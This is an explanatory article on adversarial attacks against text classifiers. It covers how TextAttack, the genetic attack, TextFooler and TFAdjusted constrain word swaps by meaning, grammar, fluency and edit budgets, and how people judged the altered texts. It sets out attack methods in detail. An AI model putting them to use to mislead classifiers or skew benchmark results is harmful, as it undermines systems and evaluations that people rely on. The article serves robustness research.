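# Quality constraints in adversarial text generation: grammar, readability, meaning and perturbation budgets

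## What the constraints are and how a search applies them

An adversarial text is an input that someone has altered to make a language system handle it wrongly. The system might be a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, a translation program, or a chatbot answering exam questions. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaces "perfect", the same classifier rates the sentence as negative, with confidence that rounds to 100%.

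Researchers build such texts to find out where a model depends on wording that should not matter, and sometimes to train a better model on them. The results are only informative if the altered text is still a fair test of the model. A classifier that changes its label when "perfect" becomes "dreadful" has made no mistake, and its failure on a string of random letters shows little. Attacks therefore include constraints, which are conditions that the altered text must meet, usually a score that has to pass a threshold. The choice of constraints largely determines what a successful attack shows.

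*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes the constraints in its definition of a successful adversarial text. The target model F, which the attacker wants to mislead, must handle the original text x correctly. The altered text x′ is then successful if a goal function G(F, x′) and all the constraints C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) are true.

### The four parts of an attack

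Besides a goal and constraints, an attack has a transformation, which is the set of possible edits, and a search method, which sets the order in which the attack tries them. TextAttack, an open-source Python library, builds every attack from these four parts. Its goal functions include getting the model to predict any wrong class, getting it to predict one particular wrong class and, for translation, getting it to produce an output that shares no word with the original translation. A transformation might swap a word for a thesaurus synonym or a letter for a look-alike.

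Whether an altered sentence counts as a valid attack can depend on the choice of constraint. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses an attack on an English-to-German translator as its running example. The attacker wants "22°C" to appear in the German output, and achieves this by changing "Save me it's over 100°F" to "Save me it's over 102°F". The altered sentence fails a constraint that requires the meaning to stay the same, because 102 is not 100, but it passes one that requires only that a reader find nothing odd.

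The transformation and the constraints together determine the search space, which is the set of texts the search may visit. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate its size for word substitution without constraints. A text of W words with T substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, so ten words with five substitutes each have about 60 million. They also ran the same search algorithms in three spaces, each with its own source of substitutes and its own constraints, against BERT, a Google language model they had fine-tuned on Yelp reviews. They measured attack success rate, the share of correctly handled inputs for which the search finds a misleading text. Plain greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of these inputs in the first space, 63.2% in the second and 93.2% in the third. Within the first space, the success rates of ten search algorithms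 ranged only from 29.9% to 47.2%.

So the search space mattered more than the search algorithm, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the constraints from that of the substitutes. TextAttack now includes 24 published attacks, up from 16 in 2020, and its documentation advises against comparing them unmodified, because a higher success rate may be due only to a looser constraint. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same scheme to benchmark questions for large language models and adds the unusual constraint that the target model must answer wrongly while a set of reference models still answer correctly.

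### Why text needs explicit constraints

For images, one constraint that is easy to check is usually enough. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) describes the common rule, which accepts an altered image if no pixel has changed by more than a fixed amount. If that amount is small enough, nobody can see the difference, so the correct label cannot have changed and the picture looks no worse than before.

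The smallest possible edit to text is a whole character, which a reader can see, and even an edit that small can change the meaning ("boat" and "goat" differ by one letter). In an image-generation example from *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), an attack with a budget of two character edits plainly changed the meaning of several captions. The image generator drew the new captions correctly, so the fault lay in the attack. When a further constraint barred edits that produced a new dictionary word, the captions kept their meaning, except where the new word was missing from the dictionary, as "smurfs" was.

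Morris and colleagues propose four families of constraint instead of a single distance. They illustrate each family with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates the constraint.

| Family | Altered line | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The meaning has changed |
| Grammaticality | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The change adds a grammatical error |
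| Overlap | Shall i conpp\$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Too many characters differ |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | A reader may notice that someone has altered it |

A text can satisfy one family of constraints and violate another. The "winter's" line has flawless grammar but changes the meaning, while the "compares" line still means what Shakespeare meant despite its grammatical error. Which constraints an attack should respect depends on its setting. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. People who download an illegal PDF know that the uploader has tampered with it and do not care, so the attack does not need to meet a non-suspicion constraint. Roth and colleagues mention an attack that imitates the English of non-native speakers, for which a grammar check would make no sense.

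Preserving a text's meaning also doesn't always preserve its correct answer. Morris and colleagues point out that if the task is to classify a passage as Modern or Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label. An adversarial text is valid if people judge its correct answer to be the same as the original's, and a text can pass every automatic constraint without being valid.

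### The measures behind the constraints

Most semantic constraints rest on cosine similarity. A model turns a word or a sentence into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and the similarity of two vectors x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

For single words, the constraint compares the vectors of the original word and its replacement. Ordinary word vectors suit this badly because they place words that occur in similar contexts close together, including antonyms such as "fast" and "slow". Attacks therefore often use counter-fitted vectors, which are ordinary vectors adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. For whole texts, a sentence encoder turns each text into one vector, and the constraint compares those vectors. The usual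 encoder in this literature is Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, and TextAttack sets its default threshold for sentence similarity at 0.8. Swapping one word changes the vector of a long text less than that of a short one, so TextAttack can also restrict the comparison to a window of a few words.

BERTScore compares two texts token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. BERT gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding text, and BERTScore matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. Precision is the average similarity over the tokens of the altered text, and recall is the average over the tokens of the original. The recommended setting in TextAttack is F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

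All of these scores come from models, and models make errors. In an example from Morris, the Universal Sentence Encoder gives "Two men are sitting down" and "Two women are standing down" a similarity of 0.93. The target model has to judge whether the sentence follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". When the second version replaces the first, the model correctly changes its answer from yes to contradiction, but an attack with a similarity threshold of 0.8 would count the change as a mistake. Morris calls texts that wrongly pass the constraint second-order adversarial examples.

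To measure how often a similarity score stays high after the meaning changes, Morris ran two attacks on 100 sampled texts from each dataset. The first swapped in synonyms to mislead classifiers. The second replaced at least three words with antonyms and succeeded if the similarity score stayed high. At any given threshold, the first attack succeeded more than twice as often as the second. The Universal Sentence Encoder distinguished the two kinds of success better than BERTScore did for all nine classifiers. This is surprising because BERTScore matches human ratings of machine translations more closely.

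Grammar is easier to check by rule. The grammatical error count is the number of errors reported by a checker, usually LanguageTool, a free program with thousands of hand-written rules for English. TextAttack's grammar constraint limits how many more errors the altered text may have than the original, with a default of zero. If the original has two errors, the altered text may also have two, but they can be different errors because the constraint compares only the totals. Other tests need less computation, such as requiring that a noun replace a noun.

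Language model entropy measures how predictable a text is. A language model gives each token a probability in the light of the tokens before it, and for a text of n tokens the entropy is the average negative log-probability:

H = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is e^H. Take four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative logarithms are 1.61, 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.50 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The perplexity is 4.47, as if the model had been choosing among four or five equally likely tokens each time. Now let a clumsy synonym cut the second probability from 0.1 to 0.001. Its term rises to 6.91, the average to 2.65 and the perplexity to 14.1. (A real swap would also change the probabilities of the tokens after it.)

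In a text of forty tokens, the same swap would add only 0.12 to the average and about 12% to the perplexity. A limit on the perplexity of the whole text can therefore let through one bad word in a long passage. Morris instead limits the drop in log-probability at the swapped word, which may not be 2.0 or more under GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. With natural logarithms, 2.0 is a factor of about 7.4, so the hundredfold drop in the example would exceed the limit.

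Language model entropy in the sense above is strictly cross-entropy, which scores the tokens that are actually in the text. In information theory, entropy is a property of a probability distribution. At one position in a text it is −Σ p(w) ln p(w), summed over every token w that the model might predict there, so it is the same whichever token the text uses. Suppose the model gives one continuation a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. The entropy of that next-token distribution is 0.06 nats, but if the text contains the unlikely continuation, that token contributes 4.61 nats to the average cross-entropy. A fluency constraint needs cross-entropy because the entropy at that position is the same whether or not the odd word appears.

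Edit distances measure overlap by counting the changes between two texts. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and the Hamming distance counts only substitutions. The result depends on whether the changes are counted in characters or words. "Compares" is one character edit from "compare", "5umm3r's" is two from "summer's" and "winter's" is four from "summer's", but each is a single word substitution. Either distance can serve as a perturbation budget, which limits how much an attack may change, for instance to a share of the words. Scores that count shared word sequences, such as BLEU from machine translation, also measure overlap, but they match human judgements of meaning less well than sentence encoders do.

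Non-suspicion has no standard score, and TextAttack does not list it among its constraint types. Researchers can test it by asking people to tell original texts from altered ones in a mixed set, or by training a classifier to do the same. Readability is a related quality, and formulas rate it using features such as word and sentence length.

### One step of a search

TextAttack's source code shows how a search applies these tests. Each step starts with the current text. Some restrictions first mark parts of it as off limits, such as common function words or words the attack has already changed. The transformation then produces a list of candidates. The program drops any that are identical to the current text and applies the constraints to the rest one after another, so each constraint checks only the candidates that passed the previous ones. The search sends only the candidates that pass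 every constraint to the target model for a score.

For a classifier, the usual score for a candidate x′ is 1 − F_y(x′), where F_y(x′) is the probability the model assigns to the correct class y. Greedy search keeps the highest-scoring candidate and repeats the step on it. Beam search keeps the best few. The search ends when a candidate meets the goal or no candidates are left.

Suppose the current text is "Perfect performance by the actor" and the transformation offers "spotless", "perfectly" and "flawed" for the first word. A part-of-speech check removes "perfectly", and a similarity check ought to remove "flawed". The target model then scores only the "spotless" version. Searches often revisit the same text, so the library also stores each result. Morris and colleagues report that this storage alone made one genetic algorithm, a search that creates new candidates from a population of old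 ones, five times faster.

An attack could instead search freely and apply the constraints once, at the end. This takes less computation per step, but the search often produces a text that fails the constraints. According to Roth and colleagues, letting any token replace any other is the most effective way to mislead a model, but it is also very likely to ruin grammar and meaning. An unconstrained search therefore tends to stop at a text with these defects, which the final filter rejects, wasting the queries used to find it. Checking the constraints at every step keeps the search among acceptable texts.

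Besides taking computing time, a strict grammar check at each step can stop the search from reaching a good sentence. For example, changing "This film is" to "These films are" one word at a time always creates an agreement error along the way.

A search that checks constraints at every step also has to check them after every operation that alters the text. Genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation, both population-based searches, combine two candidates into a new one. Two candidates with three changed words each can produce one with six, which may exceed a budget that both met. Yoo and colleagues found that the original versions of two well-known attacks of this kind did not test the combined text against the constraints, and they added the check in their own versions.

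The constraints described so far are hard constraints, which reject any candidate that fails. A soft constraint instead adds a penalty to the quantity that the search optimises. Suppose the search minimises A + λH, where A is an attack loss that falls as the target model gets closer to failing, H is the language model entropy and λ is a weight that the attacker sets. One candidate has A = 2.0 and H = 1.60, and another has A = 0.5 and H = 2.65. With λ = 1 the totals are 3.60 and 3.15, so the search selects the second candidate, although it is less fluent. Raising λ to 2 changes the totals to 5.20 and 5.80, and the search selects the first. A hard limit of H ≤ 2 would exclude the second candidate at any weight.

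Soft constraints suit searches that follow a gradient, since a yes-or-no test doesn't provide a useful one. They also distinguish a text that barely passes from one that passes easily, but they cannot guarantee anything about the final text. An attacker can combine soft and hard constraints by using a penalty during the search and a threshold at the end.

### Comparing with the original text

A constraint that measures change needs a reference text. In a search of several steps, this can be either the original text or the text from the previous step. Comparing with the previous step limits only the size of each change, so small changes can add up to a large difference from the original.

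*A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) gives the tightest possible bound on how far a vector can drift when each step is compared only with the previous one. The angle from x to y is at most the angle from x to z plus the angle from z to y. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18.2 degrees, so after two steps that each have a cosine of 0.95 with the previous vector, the cosine with the original may be as low as 0.81. It may fall to 0.58 after three steps and 0.30 after four. After five, the vector may have turned by 91 degrees, for a cosine of −0.02. The constraint then does not guarantee any similarity between the final text and the original, even though every step passed a threshold that looks strict.

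The full 91 degrees requires all five turns to go in the same direction. If each turn were at right angles to the drift so far, the cosines would multiply to 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. How far a real search drifts is an empirical question, but the search selects steps for their effect on the target model, and comparing each text with the previous one doesn't prevent the turns from going in the same direction. Comparing with the original limits the total drift, because a threshold of 0.95 then applies to the final text regardless of the number of steps.

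Changes in other measures accumulate in the same way. A limit of three character edits per step allows fifteen edits after five steps. If the grammatical error count may not rise at any step, it cannot rise overall, but a limit of one extra error per step allows five extra errors after five steps.

TextAttack has an option named compare_against_original that sets whether a constraint uses the original text (true) or the most recent version (false) as its reference. The default is true for the library's sentence encoders, grammar checks and edit distances. TextAttack's recipe for TextFooler, a word-substitution attack from 2019, instead sets the option to false for sentence similarity. It lets each swap turn the vector of a 15-word window by up to 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, so three swaps in the same window could add up to 86 degrees. The recipe also forbids changing the same word twice,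 which keeps each new word within a fixed distance of the one it replaced but doesn't limit how far the whole sentence may drift.

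## Genetic Attack and TextFooler: filtering each word swap

The genetic attack (2018), named after its search method, and TextFooler (2019) replace words in a text with near-synonyms until a classifier's output changes. Most later research on constraints builds on these two attacks. Both use counter-fitted vectors to find candidate words and test each candidate before adding it to the text.

### Counter-fitted vectors

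Counter-fitting began as a repair for dialogue systems. A program that finds restaurants must treat "pricey" as a match for "expensive" and "cheaper" as its opposite, but ordinary word vectors put all three close together. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, adjusted existing vectors by minimising the sum of three penalties. If d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two words, the penalties are:

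- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which reaches zero once the vectors stand at a right angle;
- for each pair of synonyms, d itself, which shrinks as the vectors come together;
- for each pair of words that were close neighbours beforehand, any increase in d, so that the rest of the vocabulary stays roughly in place.

In one common set of word vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". After counter-fitting, they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Counter-fitting removed the antonyms, but "afford" is a verb and cannot replace "expensive". The new neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC".

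Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, used WordNet, a lexical database, to classify the 30 nearest neighbours of each word that TextFooler had replaced in a set of news items. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense that the sentence required, 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense, and 1.55 were different forms of the same word. None were antonyms, as expected, because WordNet had also supplied antonyms for the counter-fitting. The remaining 27.22 fit none of these categories. WordNet's synonym lists are short, so a few of these may be usable, but Chiang and Lee found most of them unrelated to the original word. An attack that draws on these neighbours therefore depends heavily on its later filters.

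### The genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, assumed an attacker who can send texts to the target model and see its confidence in each class, but who knows nothing about its internals. Their attack makes every swap with the same routine:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and leaving out common articles and prepositions.
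2. Take its 8 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors and drop any at a Euclidean distance of more than 0.5.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, score its fit to the surrounding words with a language model, and keep the best 4.
4. Query the target model with each of the 4 and keep the one that most raises the probability of the wrong class.

The distance limit of 0.5 can apply to either the Euclidean distance or its square. For vectors of length 1, the first corresponds to a minimum cosine similarity of 0.875 and the second to 0.75. TextAttack's version limits the squared distance, and Morris and colleagues also give 0.75 as the threshold for this attack.

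The language model filter works by rank. It keeps the best four candidates however poor they are, and if only four neighbours lie within the distance limit it removes nothing. In one of the successful attacks that Alzantot and colleagues print, "the one part I considered slightly funny" has become "the one part I regarded slightly funny", which is not English. A language model also measures only how well a word fits. "Good" fits almost anywhere that "bad" does, so the attack relies on the vectors to keep antonyms out. (GBDA, a later attack, uses a language model differently, as a penalty on the whole text.)

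The search begins with 60 copies of the original text, each with one swap. If the copy with the highest probability of the wrong class misleads the model, the search stops. Otherwise that copy passes unchanged into the next generation, and the search creates 59 new texts. Each has two parents, drawn at random with better odds for higher-scoring texts. In a step called crossover, the child takes each word from one parent or the other with equal chance. If one parent has "horrific" for "terrible" and the other has "youngsters" for "kids", the child may inherit both changes, one or neither. The routine above then mutates the child by making one more swap. The search stops after 20 generations if it hasn't misled the model.

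An attack counts as a failure if it changes more than 20% of the words in a film review or 25% of the words in a sentence in the second task. This cap does not limit how much any one word's meaning can change. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) points out that the attack can replace the same word several times, so that its meaning drifts. Together, these replacements count as only one changed word. The TextAttack version forbids changing the same word twice.

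Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 IMDB film reviews, cut to 100 words, and on 500 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether the second sentence follows from the first. The attack could edit only the second sentence. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average, and on 70% of the sentence pairs, changing 23%. The second sentence averages nine words, so the cap allows two changes, and most successful attacks must have used nearly all of the budget. A greedy search that repeated the swap routine succeeded on 52% of the reviews and none of the sentence pairs.

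### TextFooler's chain of filters

TextFooler first ranks words by how much they matter to the target model, instead of picking them at random. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) delete each word in turn and record how far the model's score for the correct class falls. If a model's positive score for a review falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when "perfect" is deleted, the importance of "perfect" is 0.35. If the deletion changes the predicted class, the rise in the new class's score is added. For example, if the scores change from 0.95 positive and 0.05 negative to 0.30 and 0.70, the importance is 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30. The attack then removes common function words from the list and works through the rest, starting with the most important.

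For each word, TextFooler collects up to 50 neighbours and passes them through three filters in a fixed order. TextAttack's recipe follows TextFooler's released code, and its settings differ from those in the paper.

| Filter, in order | In the paper | In the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | Cosine of at least 0.7 | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
| Part of speech | Same as the original word | Same, but a noun may replace a verb and the reverse |
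| Sentence encoder | Similarity above a threshold ε, with no value given | Angle of at most 0.5 radians within a 15-word window; no check on shorter texts |

The target model scores the candidates that pass all three. If any change the prediction, the attack picks the one among them whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence the most and moves on to the next word. TextFooler has no language model and no cap on changed words. It uses its part-of-speech filter to protect grammar instead, and its sentence encoder adds a check on meaning that the genetic attack lacked.

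Jin and colleagues show how filtering affects a line from a film review, "like a south of the border melrose place". With all filters on, the attack replaced "place" with "spot", which misled the model. With the sentence encoder off, it chose "mise". "Mise" evidently passed the word-vector and part-of-speech filters, so the sentence encoder most likely rejected it when all filters were on. Two more candidates, added here for illustration, show what the other filters do. The word-vector filter should remove "restaurant", which is related to "place" but not a synonym. The part-of-speech filter should remove "put", which is a synonym of "place" as a verb, because "place" is a noun here.

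In TextAttack's recipe, "put" and "mise" could both remain candidates, since the recipe lets verbs replace nouns and the line has only eight words. The winning candidate, "spot", is no better a synonym. The reviewer is comparing the film to *Melrose Place*, an American television series, and "Melrose spot" doesn't refer to anything. All three filters treated "place" as an ordinary noun, and nothing in the lower-case text marks it as part of a name.

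Jin and colleagues list other errors that the filters let through. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". The part-of-speech filter allowed the swap because both words are verbs, but "testify" matches a different sense of "show" and doesn't agree with its subject. In another example, the verb "biking" was replaced by the noun "motorcycle". Jin and colleagues attribute this to "biking" being both a noun and a verb, and the recipe's noun–verb exception would allow the swap anyway.

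### Where the threshold of 0.84 comes from

Many later attacks and defences require a sentence similarity of about 0.84. According to the comments in TextAttack's recipe, this number comes from correcting a mistake in TextFooler's code.

Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between two vectors in radians. It runs from 1 for the same direction to 0 for opposite directions. TextFooler's code left out the division by π and required 1 − θ to be at least 0.5, so it accepted angles up to 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees. On the proper scale, that limit is

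1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841

The 0.84 threshold is therefore a conversion of the 0.5 in the code, and nobody had found that people consider a sentence's meaning intact above it. With the division in place, a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted any angle up to 90 degrees, so the mistake made the filter far stricter than the number in the code suggests.

The scale matters when other papers reuse the limit. Hauser, Meng and colleagues correctly convert it to a cosine of 0.878 in *BERT is Robust!* (2021). *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) adopts 0.84 but describes the score as a cosine, which would allow an angle of almost 33 degrees. The averages in TextFooler's results may have the same problem. Jin and colleagues report a mean similarity of 0.57 for altered news items and call it a cosine. If the uncorrected function produced it, the true cosine is about 0.91.

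### How well TextFooler succeeded

Jin and colleagues attacked three models on each of seven datasets. The figures below are for BERT, the strongest of the three. The success rates are calculated from the two accuracies.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film review sentences) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% |
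| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% |
| AG News (topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 96% | 18.5% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 89% | 15.2% |

They also compared TextFooler with the genetic attack on IMDB, with an older kind of neural network as the target. TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of reviews and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%. The genetic attack's figures are identical to those in its own paper, where the reviews were at most 100 words long. TextFooler's reviews averaged 215 words, so the shares of changed words are not directly comparable.

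The two attacks also had different constraints. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under TextFooler's constraints, against BERT on MR, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of inputs and TextFooler's search on 91.1%. TextFooler's lead in the original comparison therefore probably came from its looser constraints. The advantage of its search is that it needed only 77 queries per text, compared with about 3,200 for the genetic search.

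The sentence encoder, the last filter in the chain, restrained the attack only slightly. Without it, BERT's accuracy after the attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. Replacing the importance ranking with a random choice of words had a much larger effect, raising accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 68.3%. On SNLI, the filter also hardly changed the average similarity. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is because the encoder is insensitive to changes in short sentences. If their code exempted texts of under 15 words from the filter, as the recipe does, a simpler explanation is that most SNLI sentences never reached it.

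### What the human judges answered

Both groups asked people to check the altered texts. Alzantot and colleagues had 20 volunteers label 100 altered reviews as positive or negative, and the answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. The volunteers then rated how much each altered review differed from its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, and the researchers concluded that the perceived difference was small. The middle of the scale is 2.5, so it would be fairer to say that the volunteers found the reviews slightly nearer to similar than to different.

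For TextFooler, two native speakers judged 100 texts from each of MR and SNLI. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the grammar of the altered texts at 4.01 on MR and 4.27 on SNLI, against 4.22 and 4.50 for the originals. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. They also marked each altered sentence as similar to its original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the scores averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.

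The labelling questions are more useful because they test whether the correct answer stayed the same. They support the claim that most altered reviews were valid, although people also disagree about unaltered texts, so the attack did not cause every mismatch. But a review can lose much of its content and remain clearly negative, while in SNLI a small change can alter the correct answer. For example, "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running.

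Similarity ratings cannot fill this gap. Morris and colleagues observe that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. With TextFooler's settings, one of their attacks changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". A judge could reasonably call the two phrases similar, but the change reverses the reviewer's opinion on whether the film is memorable, so the model's switch from negative to positive is arguably correct. Hauser and colleagues add that raters comparing two long documents will not bother to look for the few words that changed.

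The remedy is to show people the change and ask whether it preserves the meaning. Morris and colleagues later re-rated both attacks this way, and the average scores fell short of "agree". Hauser and colleagues showed crowd workers single swaps from TextFooler, with the changed word highlighted and a few words of context. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average was 3.47, and 24% of the swaps scored above 5 (somewhat agree).

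Most attacks need several swaps, and each additional swap lowers the chance that all of them are acceptable. If each swap has a 24% chance of being acceptable, the chance for all of them is about 6% with two swaps and 1.4% with three. Based on how many words TextFooler changes, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of its successful attacks consist entirely of swaps that preserve the meaning. The calculation wrongly treats swaps as independent, but they argue that this makes the estimate too high, if anything. Requiring every swap to preserve the meaning is also stricter than testing validity, since a review with one bad swap can still have the same correct label.

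## TFAdjusted: grammatical error counts and thresholds set by human ratings

TFAdjusted (2020) is a version of TextFooler with stricter constraints. Morris and colleagues built it after finding that many texts produced by TextFooler and the genetic attack had lost their original meaning or gained grammatical errors. They kept TextFooler's search, raised its similarity thresholds to levels based on human ratings, and added a limit on grammatical errors. TextFooler had misled BERT on 85% to 95% of inputs, depending on the dataset, while TFAdjusted succeeded on 5% to 15%.

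### The audit of the two older attacks

The audit covered TextFooler run against BERT and the genetic attack run against an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. For each combination of attack and dataset, the researchers drew 100 successful attacks and collected ten ratings of each from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted. They rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

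Morris and colleagues required an average rating of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, where 3 means "not sure". They suggest that TextFooler did better because of its sentence encoder, but the two attacks also differed in their target models and word filters. Individual ratings were noisy, and on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most popular answer for a text.

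In his paper on second-order adversarial examples, Morris reports this result as people rating the attacks as preserving meaning "around 65% of the time". That number is probably 3.28 divided by 5, which would make it a point on the rating scale rather than the share of texts that preserved meaning.

Some of the changes reverse the reviewer's opinion. TextFooler turned "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue" into "a story pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new sentence.

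The audit also tested non-suspicion. Workers saw a shuffled mix of original and TextFooler-altered sentences from MR and guessed whether each was real or computer-altered.

| | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 814 | 186 |
| Altered sentences | 430 | 570 |

The workers were right in 1,384 of 2,000 cases, or 69.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Some later papers cite 69.2% as the share of altered texts that people noticed. That share was 57%, and the workers also flagged 18.6% of the untouched sentences. Both numbers matter, because a judge who called everything altered would catch every altered text and still have an accuracy of 50%. The test used only MR because long texts take too long to judge. (A later attack, TokenConstr, comes with its own study of what readers notice.)

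### Errors that people rarely make

LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. TextFooler's share ranged from 20.1% on the MultiNLI dataset to 61.2% on Yelp. Much of this variation probably comes from the number of words swapped, since each swap can introduce an error. According to Jin and colleagues' figures, TextFooler changes about 21 words in an average Yelp review and 13 in an IMDB review, but only three in an MR sentence and fewer than two in a MultiNLI sentence.

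Certain errors multiplied. The table shows how often LanguageTool reported them in 3,115 pairs of original and altered texts from both attacks.

| Error | Example from an altered text | In originals | In altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |
| Pronoun followed directly by an "-ing" verb | "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |
| "A" before a plural | "a grates, lanky flick" | 20 | 294 |
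| Wrong verb form after a word like "can't" | "i can't compares" | 25 | 328 |
| Noun directly after "it" | "wry it game" | 6 | 73 |
| No verb after a word like "can" | "we can appreciative it" | 4 | 46 |
| Wrong verb form after "they" | "they does" | 7 | 78 |

Together, these errors rose from 67 to 1,054. Most involve the right part of speech in the wrong form, and TextFooler's filters do little to stop this. A word's neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors include its other forms. The part-of-speech check in TextAttack, adapted from TextFooler's code, uses coarse tags by default, which label both "know" and "knew" as verbs.

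### The error count as a constraint

LanguageTool returns a list of matches, one for each problem it finds in a text. Besides its hand-written rules, it uses statistics to find unusual word sequences and language model perplexity to find commonly confused words. In the code of TextAttack, the grammatical error count E is the length of this list, so a spelling mistake counts as much as a wrong verb. A candidate x′ passes if

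E(x′) − E(x) ≤ k

where x is the original text and k is the number of extra errors allowed. TFAdjusted sets k to zero and applies the test at every step of the search.

TextFooler changed the phrase "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". Suppose LanguageTool finds no errors in the original. Replacing "grating" with "grates" raises the error count to one, so TFAdjusted rejects the candidate. The count stays at zero when "lanky" replaces "emaciated", so that candidate passes the grammar check. "Lanky" is an odd word for a film, but only the similarity constraints can remove it.

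Because the test compares only total error counts, a swap that happens to replace a misspelled word allows a later swap to introduce a new error.

A larger weakness is that the constraint stops only the errors that LanguageTool detects. The sentences in MR are lowercase and tokenized, with spaces around the punctuation, and Morris and colleagues warn that a rule-based checker has difficulty parsing some of this text.

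LanguageTool can also miss errors in ordinary text. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and changed the verbs by a rule that always makes a correct sentence ungrammatical. The rule altered an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors. If each report corresponds to one wrong verb, it missed more than three quarters of them. Wrong verb forms are among the most common errors that word-swap attacks introduce.

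TextAttack has an alternative that counts acceptable sentences instead of errors, using a BERT model trained to classify English sentences as acceptable or not. The model might detect mistakes that no rule covers, but it can also misclassify sentences, and an attack's search may find those cases.

### Setting thresholds from ratings

Morris and colleagues wanted to replace TextFooler's thresholds, which had no basis in human judgement. They first showed workers pairs of words without a surrounding sentence and asked them to rate whether replacing the first word with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity in steps of 0.02, compared the groups' average ratings, and chose a minimum similarity of 0.9. The TextFooler recipe in TextAttack uses 0.5, so the new minimum reduced the largest permitted angle between two word vectors from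 60 degrees to 26.

Rating words in isolation is quick, but it cannot show whether a swap suits a particular sentence. For example, a worker might well accept "spot" for "place" in general, even though the swap would ruin a reference to *Melrose Place*.

The researchers then kept the word threshold at 0.9 and generated altered texts at five sentence thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99. For each threshold, they collected ten ratings on each of 100 texts, using the same question as in the audit. The average rating reached "agree" at 0.98, so they adopted that threshold. It allows an angle of up to 11.5 degrees between the two sentence vectors, compared with 28.6 degrees in TextFooler.

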